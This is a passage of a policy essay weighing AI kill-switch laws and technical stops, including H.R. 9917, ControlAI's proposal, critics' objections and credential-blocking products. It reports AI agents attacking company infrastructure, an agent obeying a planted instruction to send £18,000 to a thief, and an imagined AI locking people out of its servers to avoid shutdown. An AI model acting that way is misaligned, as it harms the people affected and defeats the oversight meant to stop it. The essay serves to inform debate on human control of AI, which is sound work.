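| California's executive order | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Recommendations due by 16 November 2026 |

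### The case for a guaranteed last resort

Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way of shutting down their own systems, even as those systems begin to move money and control equipment. The events of 2026 support him, since OpenAI built its central off switch for research only after agents had attacked another company and OpenAI's infrastructure. A legal duty would make every large developer build one before such an incident.

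A government order could also overcome a company's reluctance to stop. A developer loses money and research time when it shuts down a model, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it delays the shutdown. An official with no stake in finishing OpenAI's test might have stopped it after the alert of 27 June, but only if someone had told the official about the alert.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, adds that one developer may notice a serious problem in another's system but need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in shows how easily such a warning can go astray. ControlAI wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once, and suggests an international switch.

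The US government already has some of this power, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States can treat advanced AI as a national security asset but has no coherent legal standard for when to do so. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore prefer a kill switch law to none. H.R. 9917 would require a finding that an incident had occurred, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a right of appeal. But it wouldn't repeal the export control power, so an administration could still use export controls, which have fewer conditions.

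### Misuse, mistakes and a new target

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he predicts that the law is far more likely to be "used in the wrong ways" or to create unexpected problems. The timing of the Hugging Face attack supports his doubt about speed, and the bill's wording gives some grounds for his prediction.

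The definition of a loss of control has no minimum level of harm. If the furniture maker's agent obeys a planted instruction and sends £18,000 to a thief, it is arguably pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, the definition could make that a covered incident if the agent's model belonged to a covered company. An administration in dispute with an AI company could probably find such an incident whenever it wanted. The response would have to be proportionate, but the secretary would judge that too.

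A mistaken shutdown could do harm before an appeal was decided. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could therefore wait a week for its first answer, which would come from the same department that made the mistake. It could then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

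If an appeal suspended the order, however, a dangerous system could keep running for the same week. As a compromise, the secretary could order a stop at once, but a judge would have to confirm it within two or three days. That would shorten most mistaken stops without delaying the first response.

A shutdown that works as intended can also do harm, because hospitals or electricity companies may depend on the model. H.R. 9917 directs the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and to consider requiring companies to be able to move work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's section on emergency orders, where a hurried official would look, doesn't repeat the instruction to consider infrastructure.

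The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the objection furthest. It opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, but this is a reason to put the switch on separate equipment rather than go without one.

An attacker who stole the means of triggering a switch, or who sent a convincing false order, could cut off every business that used the model. The danger grows with the number of systems one switch controls, so ControlAI's plan to stop several companies at once would be the most attractive target. H.R. 9917 carries less of this risk, because each company would carry out its own orders and could telephone the department before acting. That call would take time, and the company would need to have agreed in advance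 whom to call.

Thierer also worries that companies will do only what the law requires, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". This seems most likely if a company can comply by describing a switch on paper. Regular independent tests, which California is considering, would at least check that the switch works.

### How narrow a stop can be

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Much of the disagreement arises because people imagine switching off different things. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran have in mind a few of the world's most expensive models, and would let officials start by slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities.

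Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, prefers to rely on permissions and isolation. These can restrict one agent without affecting anybody else, and they work before harm occurs, so nobody has to recognise an emergency first. A payment limit and a separate bank account would help the furniture maker far more than a federal power to order a stop. But isolation failed at OpenAI. Permissions and isolation reduce the number of emergencies, but somebody still needs a way to stop an agent that gets past them.

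Commercial products already offer stops of different scope. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. It does this by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, a claim customers should test.

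The scope of a legal order depends on what the company can technically do, which is why Anthropic had to cut off every user of Fable and Mythos. A law requiring developers to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use could make government orders less disruptive. Critics who fear broad shutdowns have a reason to support that requirement in H.R. 9917, even if they oppose the emergency power.

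A narrow stop may not end the activity, however. If officials suspend only one of an attacker's five accounts, the attacker can keep using the other four. Officials should start with the smallest stop that would contain the known danger and widen it if the activity continues, unless the harm would become irreversible in the meantime.

### Models run locally or abroad

A developer can stop a model only on computers it controls. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy, and an order to the developer wouldn't affect those copies. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026), Lieu argued for urgency by citing hacks by "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. A shutdown order could work for those models. H.R. 9917 directs the secretary to consider how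 companies release their weights when updating the bill's definitions, but new definitions wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Control over chips might extend a government's reach further. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips run only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing the authorisation would cut off the computing an AI system needs, whoever had made the model. Older chips would still work without one, though. The risk of misuse would also be much larger, because whoever issued the authorisations could shut down lawful users as easily as dangerous ones.

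National borders limit these powers too. H.R. 9917's definition of a covered company isn't limited to American companies, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. American or European authorities could threaten a foreign developer's business in their own markets, but they couldn't easily shut down a computer in a country that refused to help.

The British government holds that no national switch exists, and it has rejected an amendment on the subject. Its view is hard to dispute as a description of the technology, because British companies use models that run in many countries and no single control reaches them all. It is a weaker argument against having any legal power, since a government could still order a data centre, network or bank within its borders to act. British users have also learned that a foreign government can switch off a model they depend on.
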